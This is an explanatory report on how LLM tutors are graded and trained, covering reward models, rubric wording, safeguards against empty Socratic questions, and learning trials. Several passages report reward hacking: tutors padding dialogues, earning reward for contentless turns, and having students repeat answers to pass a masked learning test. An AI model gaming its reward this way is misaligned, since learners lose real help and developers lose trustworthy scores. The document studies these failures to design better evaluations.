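*PEARL* has two safeguards relevant to endless questioning. The first is a completion gate, for which the judge decides whether the dialogue covered the necessary steps, dealt with the student's mistakes and helped the student reach the right answer. If not, the gate sets every teaching-quality score to zero. A tutor that asks "What do you think?" until time runs out would normally earn nothing, however well the judge rated its questions.

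The gate works less well if the student can finish without help. In a sample of 500 dialogues, *PEARL*'s simulated student made a correct attempt in 65.7% of its turns and an incorrect one in 4.5%. Such a student could solve the problem even if the tutor asked several empty questions, and the judge might then credit the tutor with progress the student would have made anyway.

The second safeguard penalises long dialogues. Chang and colleagues first round each quality score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, then apply

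final score = L + (rounded score − L) × 0.98^(N − N_min)

Here L is the bottom of the score's band, N is the number of turns, and N_min is the number of turns in the shortest completed dialogue from the same group of attempts. A score of 0.9 lies in the band that starts at 0.8, so ten extra turns reduce it to 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98^10, or about 0.88. The penalty cannot move a dialogue into a lower band. It still matters because training compares dialogues within a group, and when two have the same quality score, the shorter one ends up with the higher final score.

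When Chang and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning without this penalty, the average dialogue grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. The judge's score for guidance rose from 84.2 to 91.2, and its score for encouraging reflection rose from 57.9 to 90.8. After two further changes to the reward, the average was 15.0 rounds, and adding the penalty cut it to 6.9. The guidance score then fell from 93.3 to 88.6, but the reflection score rose slightly and accuracy improved from 88.4 to 94.0. The tutor could evidently drop half its turns with little loss in the judge's scores. Some of those turns may have been empty questions, but Chang and colleagues don't report what they contained.

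These scores come from the same reward model that trained the tutor. An outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the gain in guidance over the original model at 4.2 points, compared with the reward model's 9.5, but scored the gain in reflection similarly. In blind comparisons of dialogues, teachers preferred the trained tutor in 64% of pairs and the original in 31%. The training therefore produced a better tutor overall, even if the reward model overstated the improvement in guidance.

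Developers use several other safeguards. The reward in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) uses more than one LLM judge, so that the tutor doesn't adapt to the quirks of a single one, and subtracts a penalty if any judge rejects the dialogue. Macina and colleagues, in *The Assistance Dilemma*, penalise the tutor for making false statements and for giving away the solution. The table shows how each kind of safeguard would probably treat empty questions.

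| Safeguard | A tutor that asks only empty questions | A tutor that mixes empty questions with real help |
|---|---|---|
| Completion gate | Stops it, unless the student can finish alone | Has no effect if the student finishes |
| Turn-count penalty | Discourages it if other attempts finish sooner | Discourages extra turns, but not an empty question in place of a good one |
| Veto on false or unsafe content | Stops it only when a student's dangerous idea needs correcting | Same |
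| Penalty for revealing the answer | Has no effect | Has no effect |
| Approval from several judges | Stops it only if at least one judge rejects empty questions | Same |

No one has tested these safeguards on empty questions specifically. The right-hand column is the greater concern, because a tutor that never helps would be easy to notice, while one that wastes every third turn could pass nearly all these checks. The turn-count penalty comes closest to catching it, but it compares each dialogue only with the tutor's other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt has the same number of wasted turns, none loses points for them. Using several judges helps if they have different biases, but judges that share a rubric that gives credit for simply asking a question may all approve the same empty one.

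## What students do after the question

An experienced teacher can see that "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" gives a student something to reason about, but can't tell from the question whether the student will do it. One student might write, "Less, but I added something, so that can't be right." Another might guess "more", and a third might ask for the answer. A model grader that scores only the tutor's reply has the same problem, because the student responds after the text it reads. Even a full transcript doesn't show whether the student could add 1/4 and 2/5 the next day.

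### Whether students take up the tutor's help

Neagu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score 9,490 chats from nine datasets. It rated each tutor turn with the five-point scaffolding rubric described earlier, and each student turn for uptake, which is how far the student followed the tutor's lead. Uptake runs from +1 (the student only follows) to −1 (the student overrides the tutor). The table gives the averages for each dataset and the rank correlation between the two scores.

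| Dataset | Who took part | Scaffolding | Uptake | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human teachers, simulated students | 3.70 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| MathTutorBench | Human tutors, real and simulated students | 3.97 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| QATD2k | Human tutors, real school pupils | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| PATS | Simulated tutors and students | 3.60 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| CoMTA | Khan Academy's Socratic chatbot, real students | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
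| RECIPE4U | Chatbot for English writing, university students | 2.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| StemChat | Guiding chatbot for science and engineering, university students | 2.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| StudyChat | General chatbot, university computing students | 1.67 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| MathsChat | Chatbot with no instruction to scaffold, university mathematics students | 1.41 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

The first four datasets are tutoring benchmarks, and their students mostly did what the tutor asked. Simulated students explain only part of this, since real pupils with human tutors averaged 0.76. Students using chatbots did what was asked much less often, except in CoMTA, a selected set of good examples. Neagu and colleagues point out that ignoring a chatbot has few social consequences. The students' ages and subjects also differed, so chatbot use may not explain the whole gap.

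More scaffolding was associated with more uptake in some datasets but made almost no difference in others. Students can also influence the tutor. In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot kept guiding the student until the student demanded the answer, then gave it.

Uptake can't distinguish an empty question from a useful one, because the rubric counts even "I don't know" as full uptake. Suppose a tutor asks the student who wrote 2/5, "What do you think about your answer?" The reply "I think it's right" would score +1. A student who ignored the question and asked, "Why can't I just add the bottoms?" would score about −0.5, despite showing more thought. Neagu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't show whether uptake is productive, and that a student who has been stuck for hours may need the answer.

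Programming courses allow a stricter check because students revise their code after each piece of feedback. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,235 submissions from an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers used an LLM judge to compare each submission with the next and assess which sentences of the AI tutor's feedback had influenced the changes, and whether the student had applied them correctly. They also had it grade the feedback on the eight MRBench criteria.

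Students were more likely to act on feedback that met the criteria, but for most criteria they were hardly more likely to apply it correctly. The clear exception was the criterion on withholding the answer, where students did better with feedback that failed it. In one semester, students correctly applied 67.8% of the advice they acted on when the feedback revealed the answer, and 50.9% when it didn't. In the other semester, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students were copying. A developer who judged questions only by the student's next step would favour giveaway questions such as "Shouldn't it be 3/6 + 2/6?"

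### Levels of help and exam results

Exams taken without the tutor avoid that problem. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations from StudyChat, where students could consult a chatbot for their assignments but not during three exams. It sorts 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students into five levels of help: minimal, prompting, hinting, explaining and solving.

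Students' earlier results and the kinds of message they had sent explained 12% to 30% of the variation in their scores, depending on the exam. Adding the average level of help to the prediction explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more, and none of these improvements was statistically significant. More help went with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

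This is weak evidence against Socratic questioning, because the students received little of it. The chatbot had no instruction to teach, and more than 95% of its replies gave an explanation or a solution. Only 288 replies prompted the student to reason, and 43 gave a hint. Averaging the replies each student received narrows the range further.

The scale also measures how much help a reply gives, not how good the help is. "Prompting" means asking the student to reason or try without directing them towards a solution, a definition that fits an empty question well. A question that pointed to the size of 2/5 would probably count as a hint, which is one level up. The study had too few replies at either level to compare their effects.

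### A test that hides the tutor's words

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and colleagues made a measure of learning part of the training itself. Their method, EDUARDO, published in October 2026, trains a tutor through conversations with a simulated student. The student is a fixed 8-billion-parameter Llama model that makes its own mistakes instead of pretending to be confused. Each conversation has a test before and after it:

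1. The student model attempts a test problem 16 times without help. The share it gets right is p_pre.
2. The tutor and student discuss a different problem that needs the same method. They might work on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, when the test asks about 34,034.
3. A program replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)" and keeps the student's messages.
4. The student model attempts the test problem 16 more times with only this masked conversation in view. The share it gets right is p_post.

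The normalised gain is the fraction of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre), if p_post is higher than p_pre

gain = p_post − p_pre, otherwise

A student who goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 7 has a gain of 0.1875 / 0.75 = 0.25. A student who goes from 12 to 13 also has a gain of 0.25, because both students closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

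The mask stops the student model from consulting the tutor's explanation during the test, so the tutor can raise the score only through what the student wrote. In the fractions example, a focused question might lead the student to write "2/5 is less than 1/2, so I can't just add the tops and bottoms", which would help with other sums. "What do you think about your answer?" might lead it to write only "I think it's right".

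### Similar gains from telling and teaching

EDUARDO's reward also depends on the judge's two pass-or-fail checks, for accuracy and for giving away the solution. To measure what each part of the method contributed, Macina and colleagues trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor, each with one part removed, and tested them on 494 new problems. The last column gives the *MathTutorBench* reward model's average score for the tutors' replies in a separate set of conversations.

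| Version | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution | Gain on the new problem | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31% | 0.25 | 7.92 |
| Without the two checks | 61% | 0.23 | 6.10 |
| Trained with a test on the tutored problem instead of a new one | 47% | 0.23 | 5.25 |

Removing the checks roughly doubled how often the tutor gave away the solution but barely changed the gain, which had a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.29 with the checks and 0.20 to 0.27 without them. Macina and colleagues conclude that giving away the solution neither raised nor lowered the measured gain, so training on the gain alone did not discourage it. They also trained a version without the mask, but its results are unreliable because 27% of its turns reached the student blank. They trained each version only once, at one model size.

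Giving away the solution can still work when the tutor's words are hidden, because the student may copy the solution into its own messages. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it. They also saw tutors earn rewards for turns with no content, in a sense the extreme case of an empty question, because the student model improved through its own attempts. Two other tutors gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14.

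The accuracy check gives some protection because it also fails a dialogue that ends before anyone corrects or points out the student's mistake. But like most of the safeguards discussed earlier, it would probably miss a few empty questions among useful ones.

The reward model gave the three versions quite different scores even though their gains were nearly equal. These gains don't show whether the higher scores reflect better teaching that this simulated student was too crude to benefit from, or credit for sounding like a tutor.

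### More questions without a reward for asking

Training changed how often the tutor asked questions, although questions were not an explicit part of the reward. Macina and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter version in 100 tutoring situations with a different simulated student, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify each of the tutor's moves.

| Move | Share before training | Share after training |
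|---|---|---|
| Guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Request for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |

The check on giving away solutions discouraged explaining and supplying answers, which together fell by about 28 percentage points. The tutor moved towards questions and requests for reasons instead. This shift is informative because training could have produced more hints or analogies, and it fits the masked test, which rewards a tutor for getting the student to write out reasoning.

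However, the training setup encouraged this shift. During training, the tutor already had instructions to let the student do the thinking and choose the next step, and the check counted a question as telling if it performed the key step for the student. Training may partly have made following those instructions a habit that lasted after they were removed.

The counts also don't measure the substance of the questions. In one published example, the tutor asks for the key difference between a sequence that adds 2 each time and one that doubles, and the student explains that the first is arithmetic and the second geometric. In another, the student has to triple 6 to continue the sequence 2, 6. The tutor asks what the second term is, then what the problem says to do to get from one term to the next, then what to do with the 6. The student can read the first two answers from the problem, so the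 exchange is close to funnelling. It still leaves the student more to do than the response from the untrained model, which stated the first step.

The tutor stopped asking students to work independently. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so the tutor gained nothing by letting the student try the next one alone.

The student, a Llama model, also doesn't learn the way a person does. It doesn't change during the conversation, so it does better on the test only when the text in front of it is more useful. A child can write down a correct line and forget it, or learn from a question without writing anything. EDUARDO shows that rewarding a tutor for what a student can do afterwards can lead the tutor to ask more questions, but not that those questions would help people learn.

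### Trials with human learners

Few studies of LLM tutoring measure how much people learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) audited 88 such studies, published mainly between 2022 and August 2026. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way, but only 10 measured human learning, and one of those 10 tested delayed retention or transfer to unfamiliar material. Some of the other 78 built components such as simulated students and never claimed to improve learning. But even among the 62 studies that specified a teaching strategy, only 10 measured human learning.

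The largest recent comparison appeared after the audit's cutoff. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people practice tests for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, before and after an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, a gain statistically equivalent to that from human tutoring.

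The study also ranked the AI tutors on their lesson plans, practice problems and behaviour in conversation. Some low-ranked tutors produced gains as large as the human tutors'. This casts doubt on the rankings as predictors of learning, but it is weaker evidence about expert judgement of questions, because the experts rated only lesson plans and practice problems. Fixed text rules scored the conversations, giving a tutor full credit for a behaviour, such as asking the student to explain, if it appeared once in the hour. In the mathematics sessions, students who correctly solved more practice problems learned more, and they tended to solve more when they exchanged more messages with the tutor.

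In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested Socratic questioning more directly. They had 400 adults write equations for problems about fencing, such as enclosing a rectangular yard with a gap for a gate. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback: the correct equation, a general explanation, an explanation of their own error, or a dialogue with a Socratic tutor. The tutor knew the correct equation and could ask several questions before revealing it.

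On new problems that used the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two explanation groups. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the researchers had predicted no benefit. The Socratic group did no better on a related problem they hadn't practised or on one that combined several skills. They spent 13.3 minutes on the session, against about 7 for the others, so extra practice could explain some of the advantage.

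In the published example, the tutor's question had substance. One participant had removed a whole side of the yard to make room for the gate, and the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it. The participant then found the correct equation. Dialogues like this led to a correct equation after 131 of 206 errors. Within the Socratic group, participants scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on the practised skills for each error they resolved rather than left unresolved. People who were already better at mathematics may have resolved more errors, so this doesn't prove that resolving them caused the higher scores.

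Asher and colleagues summarise two earlier trials that found less benefit from optional tutors. In a two-year trial of Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 middle schools, the typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. In the other, high-school students who used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes. Asher and colleagues' tutor stepped in after every error, so the difference in results may have as much to do with when a tutor intervenes as with what it asks.

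An experiment with human tutors came closer to changing the style of questioning. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) reports that tutors who received automated feedback used talk moves more often. These are conversational techniques such as asking a learner to explain an idea. Their learners also showed more reasoning. This suggests that changing how tutors talk can change what learners do in the session, but none of these trials compared focused questions with empty ones between groups.

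Learners' ratings of whether a tutor helped can be misleading, though they are easier to collect than test scores. In the fencing trial, the three groups that received explanations or Socratic dialogue rated their feedback as 0.45 standard deviations more effective than the group that saw only the correct equation did, but they did not score reliably higher on any part of the test.

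## Writing rubrics that require substance

Measuring what students learn takes time and human participants, so developers will keep grading tutors by the text of their replies. The easiest thing for them to change is the rubric. Many rubrics start from some version of "asks guiding questions", one of the criteria that Neagu and colleagues found across four sources for building or testing tutors. This criterion describes a kind of sentence but leaves the judge to decide what "guiding" means.

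### Rewriting the criterion for one mistake

The table applies five rubric wordings to replies to the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Reply F is new. The verdicts are what a careful reader would conclude from each wording, not measured results.

| Reply | Asks a guiding question | Asks about the student's error | Asks a question leading to a stated conclusion | Does so without supplying the conclusion | Does so in a question or a statement |
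|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? What does that tell you?" | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: "What do you think about your answer?" | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| C: "2/5 is less than 1/2, yet you started with 1/2 and added something to it." | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| E: "Shouldn't it be 3/6 + 2/6?" | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
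| F: "Isn't 2/5 too small, since it's less than 1/2?" | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Naming the error means telling the judge that this student added the numerators and added the denominators. That is enough to fail B, which addresses neither. E still passes because it deals with the denominators, but A becomes doubtful because it deals with the size of 2/5 and never mentions the method.

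The judge also needs to know where the reply should lead. Two conclusions would help this student: that 2/5 is too small to be the sum, and that halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, so the student can't simply count them together. A leads to the first conclusion. A tutor who has the student draw half and a third of the same bar is leading toward the second, and a rubric that listed only the first would fail that tutor unfairly. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark on supporting students with challenging behaviour, handles this by passing a reply that meets any one of its criteria, because requiring several could favour broad, abstract replies over those that apply a single approach well.

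F states the right conclusion instead of leading the student to it, and E does the conversion that the student would otherwise have to realize is needed. Both fail once the criterion requires replies to leave the conclusion to the student.

The judge should then quote the words that satisfy the rubric. This makes a careless verdict easier to catch, though it wouldn't change a careful judge's verdict. For A, the judge can quote "more or less than 1/2". For B, the best it can find is "your answer", which points to neither conclusion, and a teacher checking the judge's work could see that in seconds.

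C still fails at this point, for the sole reason that it isn't a question. Removing that requirement gives the full criterion:

> The student added the numerators and added the denominators. Pass the reply if it directs the student towards at least one of these conclusions and leaves the student to draw it: (a) 2/5 is too small, because adding something to 1/2 must give more than 1/2; (b) halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, so the student can't count them together. Before deciding, quote the words that direct the student and write down what the student still has to work out. Fail the reply if there are no such words, or if it states the conclusion or carries out the step that depends on it, even as a question. Whether the reply is phrased as a question should not affect the grade.

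This gives A and C the same score, although experts may reasonably prefer A because the student also makes the comparison. To reflect that difference, a developer can award a second point when the reply leaves the comparison to the student. The extra point would depend on how much thinking the reply leaves to the student, so a command that set the same task would also earn it.

No one has tested this wording on a model, and a judge may not follow it. The rubric of Zhao and colleagues explicitly gave no credit to tutors who answer their own questions, yet their judge credited such a turn in the chemistry dialogue described earlier. The judge also awarded a point there on the grounds that guessing a name counts as "identifying" something, though a human reader considered this low-value recall of vocabulary. Verbs such as "identify", "explain" and "reflect" leave a judge more room for loose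 interpretation than a stated conclusion about 2/5 does.

### Specifying the inference in Socratic debugging

*Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* is the published work closest to this criterion. In it, a language model first plans a chain of inferences that ends by contradicting the student's false belief. For example, one student has to write a function that returns the square of the average of two numbers. The student writes the average as x + y / 2, believing that Python adds before it divides. For the inputs 1 and 3, this belief predicts an average of 2, but the function returns 6.25, which is 2.5 squared, so Python must have divided first. The tutor's questions take the student through the chain one inference at a time.

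For each tutor turn, the judge receives the target inference, the inferences before it, the turn itself and the student's reply. The turn passes if it prompts the target inference and doesn't state it. "Where did the value 0 come from?" passes, while "Isn't it true then that range(1) must have produced the value 0?" does not.

The plans also cannot include any step that relies on knowledge contradicting the student's false belief. This rule would improve any such rubric. If a student thinks a list's pop method takes a value when it actually takes a position, a plan that starts by explaining positions gives away the correction. Conclusion (a) in the fractions rubric meets the rule, because a student who still believes in adding tops and bottoms can see that 2/5 is less than 1/2. "Fractions need a common denominator" would be a poor target, since a tutor could hardly lead the student there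 in one reply without teaching the method.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with a human evaluator on 85 of 88 turns (96.6%). This is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it appears, because the judge passed between 93.2% and 99.4% of turns for each of the 14 model configurations in the study. If the 88 turns were typical, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the human almost as often. The better evidence is that the judge consistently penalised rhetorical questions that only sought confirmation, which an indiscriminate judge could not have done.

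Empty questions are harder for this design to reject. Its instructions allow general questions such as "What's the issue?" as long as the student has to think, so only the requirement to prompt the target inference can rule out empty ones. The judge checks that requirement partly by looking for the inference in the student's reply. But the same model wrote both sides of the conversation from the plan, and was told to make each student reply match its step. A scripted student could answer "What do you think?" with the right inference, and the judge might credit the question for it. Showing the judge only the tutor's turn would remove this problem. The design also requires a question, so C would fail.

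*SocraticRepair* (2026), another tutor for debugging, scores the quality of its questions separately from premature disclosure. An LLM judge and a third-year computer science student both scored 40 turns, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for disclosure and 0.72 for question quality. The gap may mean little, because the two figures use slightly different versions of kappa and rely on one human rater, but disclosure is plausibly easier to judge than question quality.

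Tying a criterion to the next step doesn't by itself ensure that the student takes it. *MMTutorBench* (2025) takes its reference answers from what an instructor says next in a recorded mathematics lesson, and one of its six dimensions is whether the tutor's reply identifies the key observation needed at that point. A tutor who announces the observation would seem to satisfy that dimension. Another dimension penalises giving the full solution, but announcing the observation gives away far less than that.

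### Counting a leading question as telling

The judge that helped train EDUARDO, the tutor from *The Assistance Dilemma*, has the most explicit published rule against giveaway questions. It rejects a conversation in which the tutor does any of the following:

- states the final answer, even inside a question, before the student has reached it
- names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything
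- lays out the whole solution path, leaving only arithmetic or repetition

Macina and colleagues add that the judge treats a question as a statement if it names, presupposes or performs the key step, as in "what do you get when you factor out x?" They present this scoring rule as an application of Terry Wood's distinction between funnelling and focusing.

The student's 2/5 counts as an attempt, so the tutor may now suggest a common denominator. E also does the conversion, which leaves the student only 3 + 2 to add, so the judge should reject it. The boundary is sensible, but it depends on what the judge considers the key step. If the judge thinks it is knowing that a common denominator exists, "Could you use a common denominator?" also looks like telling, and the rule that permits naming a method after an attempt conflicts with the rule about questions.

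The judge must quote the offending turn to reject a conversation, and the majority of three runs decides. Requiring a quotation protects tutors from vague accusations of telling. However, the judge can accept a conversation without quoting anything, so B passes this check without the judge having to identify what it contributes. The separate accuracy check would also miss an occasional empty question. The fractions criterion therefore requires a quotation for credit as well.

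Published scoring scales also use caps, which limit the score of a reply with a serious fault whatever its other merits. *REAT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics tutor that learns from reviews of its past conversations. The paper's judge scores each turn from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. On scaffolding, it gives 2 for "pseudo-scaffolding", such as asking a rhetorical question and immediately answering it, or narrowing the student's reasoning too far. A wrong diagnosis limits a separate score for how well the tutor identified the student's difficulty.

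Keeping the scaffolding and diagnosis scores separate helps with B. The lower levels of the scaffolding scale all describe tutors who explain too much, so B doesn't clearly fit any of them, the same problem as with the rubric of Neagu and colleagues. But B should score close to 0 for diagnosis. C could do well on both scales, since neither requires a question.

The published examples suggest that the cap on narrowing is not very strict. In one, a manicure costs a fourth of a $400 hair treatment, and the student multiplies 400 by 4. The tutor asks whether "one fourth" means multiplying by 4 or by 1/4, then asks, in effect, whether that doesn't mean splitting the hair cost into four equal parts and taking one. With the second question, the tutor does the key step for the student, much as in E, and Macina and colleagues' rule would probably have counted it as telling. The dialogue nevertheless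 scored 99 out of 100, so the judge can't have capped many of its turns. The dialogue did have real merits, since the tutor moved on to a simpler example about erasers when the student kept insisting on multiplying by 4.

Three graduate students with experience in education reviewed the automatic scores and called 78% of them reasonable on average, although individual figures ranged from 66% to 93%. It is easier for an automatic score to seem reasonable to a reviewer than to match a score given independently.

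### Separate criteria for every problem

Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, in *TutorBench*, took specificity furthest. Subject experts wrote 15,220 criteria for 1,490 tutoring situations in science, mathematics and computing, an average of about ten each. A critical criterion has a weight of 5, a minor one a weight of 1, and a serious fault a weight of −5. An LLM judge decides whether each criterion is true of the reply, and

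score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that are true of the reply) / (sum of the positive weights)

Because faults don't appear in the denominator, a reply earns nothing for avoiding them. Suppose the rubric for the fractions problem gives 5 for directing the student to one of the two conclusions, 1 for a friendly tone and −5 for giving away the conversion or the answer. B earns only the point for tone, so it scores 1/6, or 0.17. If the writer replaces the penalty with 5 points for *not* giving anything away, B scores (5 + 1)/11, or 0.55, though it is no more helpful. Many tutoring rubrics give positive credit for withholding the answer, which a tutor can always earn by saying nothing useful.

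Srinivasa and colleagues collected three expert ratings for each of 2,475 criteria. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the experts' ratings 78% of the time, and the experts matched one another's 75% of the time. On the critical criteria, the judge's F1 score against the majority of the three experts was 0.82, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for the best individual expert. So a model can apply narrow criteria about as consistently as a typical expert, but these results don't show whether the criteria describe good teaching.

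Some rubric criteria would penalize good Socratic tutoring. In the published example, a student is partway through calculating a standard deviation, and the tutor must give a hint without revealing the answer. One criterion, worth 5 points, requires the tutor to explain that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units. A tutor who led the student to work that out would lose the points. The experts derived their criteria from an ideal reply they had written themselves, so a different but equally good approach can score badly.

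Srinivasa and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested ChatGPT's study mode, which is built for back-and-forth dialogue. It scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 without study mode. Study mode often met fewer criteria because it gave a partial reply that ended with a question, such as an offer to walk the student through the next part. Such an offer may well have little substance, but a partial reply that ended with a good, focused question would lose points for the same reason. Study mode's complete replies also scored lower because they were shorter and covered less. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't suit partial replies. Treating some criteria as alternatives, as *TutorCaseBench* does, would let a short reply that does one thing well score highly.

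### How much of the improvement comes from the wording

The table summarises how these rules would probably treat three of the replies to the fractions mistake.

| Design | B, the empty question | C, the useful statement | E, the giveaway question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic debugging judge | Fails, unless a scripted student reply rescues it | Fails because it isn't a question | Fails |
| EDUARDO's check on giving away solutions | Passes | Passes | Fails |
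| REAT's scaffolding and diagnosis scores | Low for diagnosis | Can score well | Capped if the judge sees it as narrowing |
| TutorBench-style criteria | Scores low if withholding the answer earns nothing | Can score well | Loses points only if a criterion covers it |

To learn whether a rubric's wording improves a judge, a researcher must have the same judge also grade the same replies with an ordinary rubric as a control. None of these four designs has had such a test. Three have figures for agreement with people, but a capable judge might have agreed just as well under plainer instructions. Macina and colleagues trained a tutor without the checks, as described earlier, but they removed both and didn't compare different wordings of either.

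Such a test would have to include empty questions, because telling questions from answers is much easier than telling good questions from empty ones. A rubric that rewarded only question marks could tell questions from answers while giving A and B the same score.

The missing experiment would have one judge score A, B, C and E, and similar sets for other problems, under both "asks guiding questions" and the rewritten criterion. A third rubric should be as long and detailed as the rewritten one but not mention the student's error, because extra instructions might make a judge more careful regardless of their content. If the rewritten criterion works for the intended reason, it should lower B's score and raise C's by more than the long control rubric does. Expert-labelled pairs would show whether those changes bring the judge closer to teachers' judgments or only make it stricter.

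### What specific criteria cost

Writing criteria for each problem takes a lot of expert time. At an assumed three minutes each, TutorBench's 15,220 criteria would take about 760 hours, not counting the ideal replies or the checks on the judge. For TutorMoments, a benchmark from Ai2, experienced mathematics teachers instead read transcripts of real tutoring and mark the moments when a tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to start and pushing the student to reason more. A language model then takes over from that point. This is a good use of teachers' time because general rubrics are bad at handling the choice of whether to help, but a developer can't have teachers mark every conversation.

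A fixed criterion also goes out of date within a conversation. Once the student sees that 2/5 is too small, the tutor needs a new goal, and a judge that still checks for the original conclusion will mark down good replies. Neagu and colleagues gave their judge the whole chat up to the turn it was scoring because the same message can deserve different scores at different points.

Developers can have a model write the criteria instead, but the score then depends on the model's diagnosis of the student. In the Socratic debugging study, the judge found as few as 59.5% of the planned chains of inference valid for one setting of GPT-5-mini and as many as 91.1% for one setting of GPT-5. Checking the plans was also harder than checking the questions, since the judge agreed with an expert on only 76.7% of 30 plans, though some disagreements were about terminology that wouldn't have affected the tutoring.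 If a plan is faulty, a judge can apply the criterion based on it perfectly and still reward the wrong question.

A grader can also diagnose the student's mistake before scoring the tutor. In REAT, GPT-5 does this in a separate step, given the correct solution, and the three reviewers found its labels plausible 87% of the time on average. But those labels include broad categories such as "concept error" and "logic error". It is much easier to tell that 2/5 shows a concept error than to identify which concept the student got wrong, and the fractions criterion depends on identifying the concept. If the grader misreads the mistake, it will fail a tutor who read it correctly.

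Strict criteria can also penalise open questions that have a real purpose. The Socratic debugging judge sometimes failed turns for including useful framing, such as "Let's trace through the code", because it didn't contribute to the target inference. The problem is more serious when a student's work doesn't reveal the error. If the student had written only 3/7, the tutor might not know where it came from, and "How did you get that?" would be the best thing to ask. The fractions criterion would fail that question because it leads to neither conclusion. One remedy is to let the judge also pass a question that would reveal the cause of the error when the student's work leaves it unclear. The judge should have to name at least two plausible causes first, or every empty question could qualify as an attempt at diagnosis.

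Tutor models can adapt to whatever a rubric rewards. Macina and colleagues ran several models on TutorMoments with and without the benchmark's rubric in the tutor's instructions. With the rubric, the score for pushing the student to reason rose from 0.48 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.31 to 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. We can't tell from the scores whether the rubric improved the teaching by explaining what good teaching is or helped the models produce what the judge rewards.

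A specific criterion is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, but not impossible. "Compare your answer with the numbers you started with" would deserve to pass for the student who wrote 2/5, because it exposes the contradiction. A tutor could then learn to say it after every wrong sum. If another student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/5, the comparison doesn't reveal the error, because 4/5 is larger than both fractions. The phrase would satisfy a general criterion about prompting students to check their work both times, but it would not satisfy a criterion written for 4/5. To catch the habit, a developer therefore has to include problems where the usual good question doesn't help.

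## Building and using contrastive calibration items

A developer who suspects that a grader rewards stock questions needs test cases whose right answers teachers have already agreed on. A contrastive item is a set of expert-labeled, near-identical replies to one student mistake that differ in form or in substance, but not both. The replies to the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 could form one item. The developer needs many more, covering different mistakes, because a grader that judges replies about fractions well may still reward empty questions on other topics.

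### Starting from real mistakes

The mistakes should come from real students, since people who invent mistakes tend to choose ones that are easy to explain. Bridge, the dataset behind the expert–novice test described earlier, is a good source for primary mathematics. In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 700 excerpts from online tutoring in grades 1 to 5, covering 120 lesson topics. They searched for exchanges in which a tutor asked a question, the student answered, and the tutor replied with a stock phrase for wrong answers, such as "Good try". Each excerpt comes with the novice tutor's reply, two replies by experienced teachers, and the teachers' notes on the type of error, their strategy and its purpose.

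Other teachers compared the replies without knowing who had written them. On a scale from −2 (much prefer the novice's reply) to 2 (much prefer the alternative), the experts' replies averaged 1.26. The pairs therefore contain real differences in quality, but they aren't finished calibration items, because the two replies differ in length, tone and content at once. The error notes also use categories such as "guess" and "careless", which are too broad to show what the student misunderstood, so someone still has to work out the misconception.

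One excerpt shows how much editing an item may need. A pupil says that 15 − 6 is 11. Without asking a question, the expert suggests counting down six numbers from 15 and lists them all, ending at 9. In the same study, one GPT-4 reply was "Are you sure about that?", followed by a suggestion to try the subtraction again. The two replies nearly pair a useful statement with an empty question, but the expert's list gives away the answer. Ending the list at "14, 13" would leave the pupil to finish the count.

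### Seven replies of the same length

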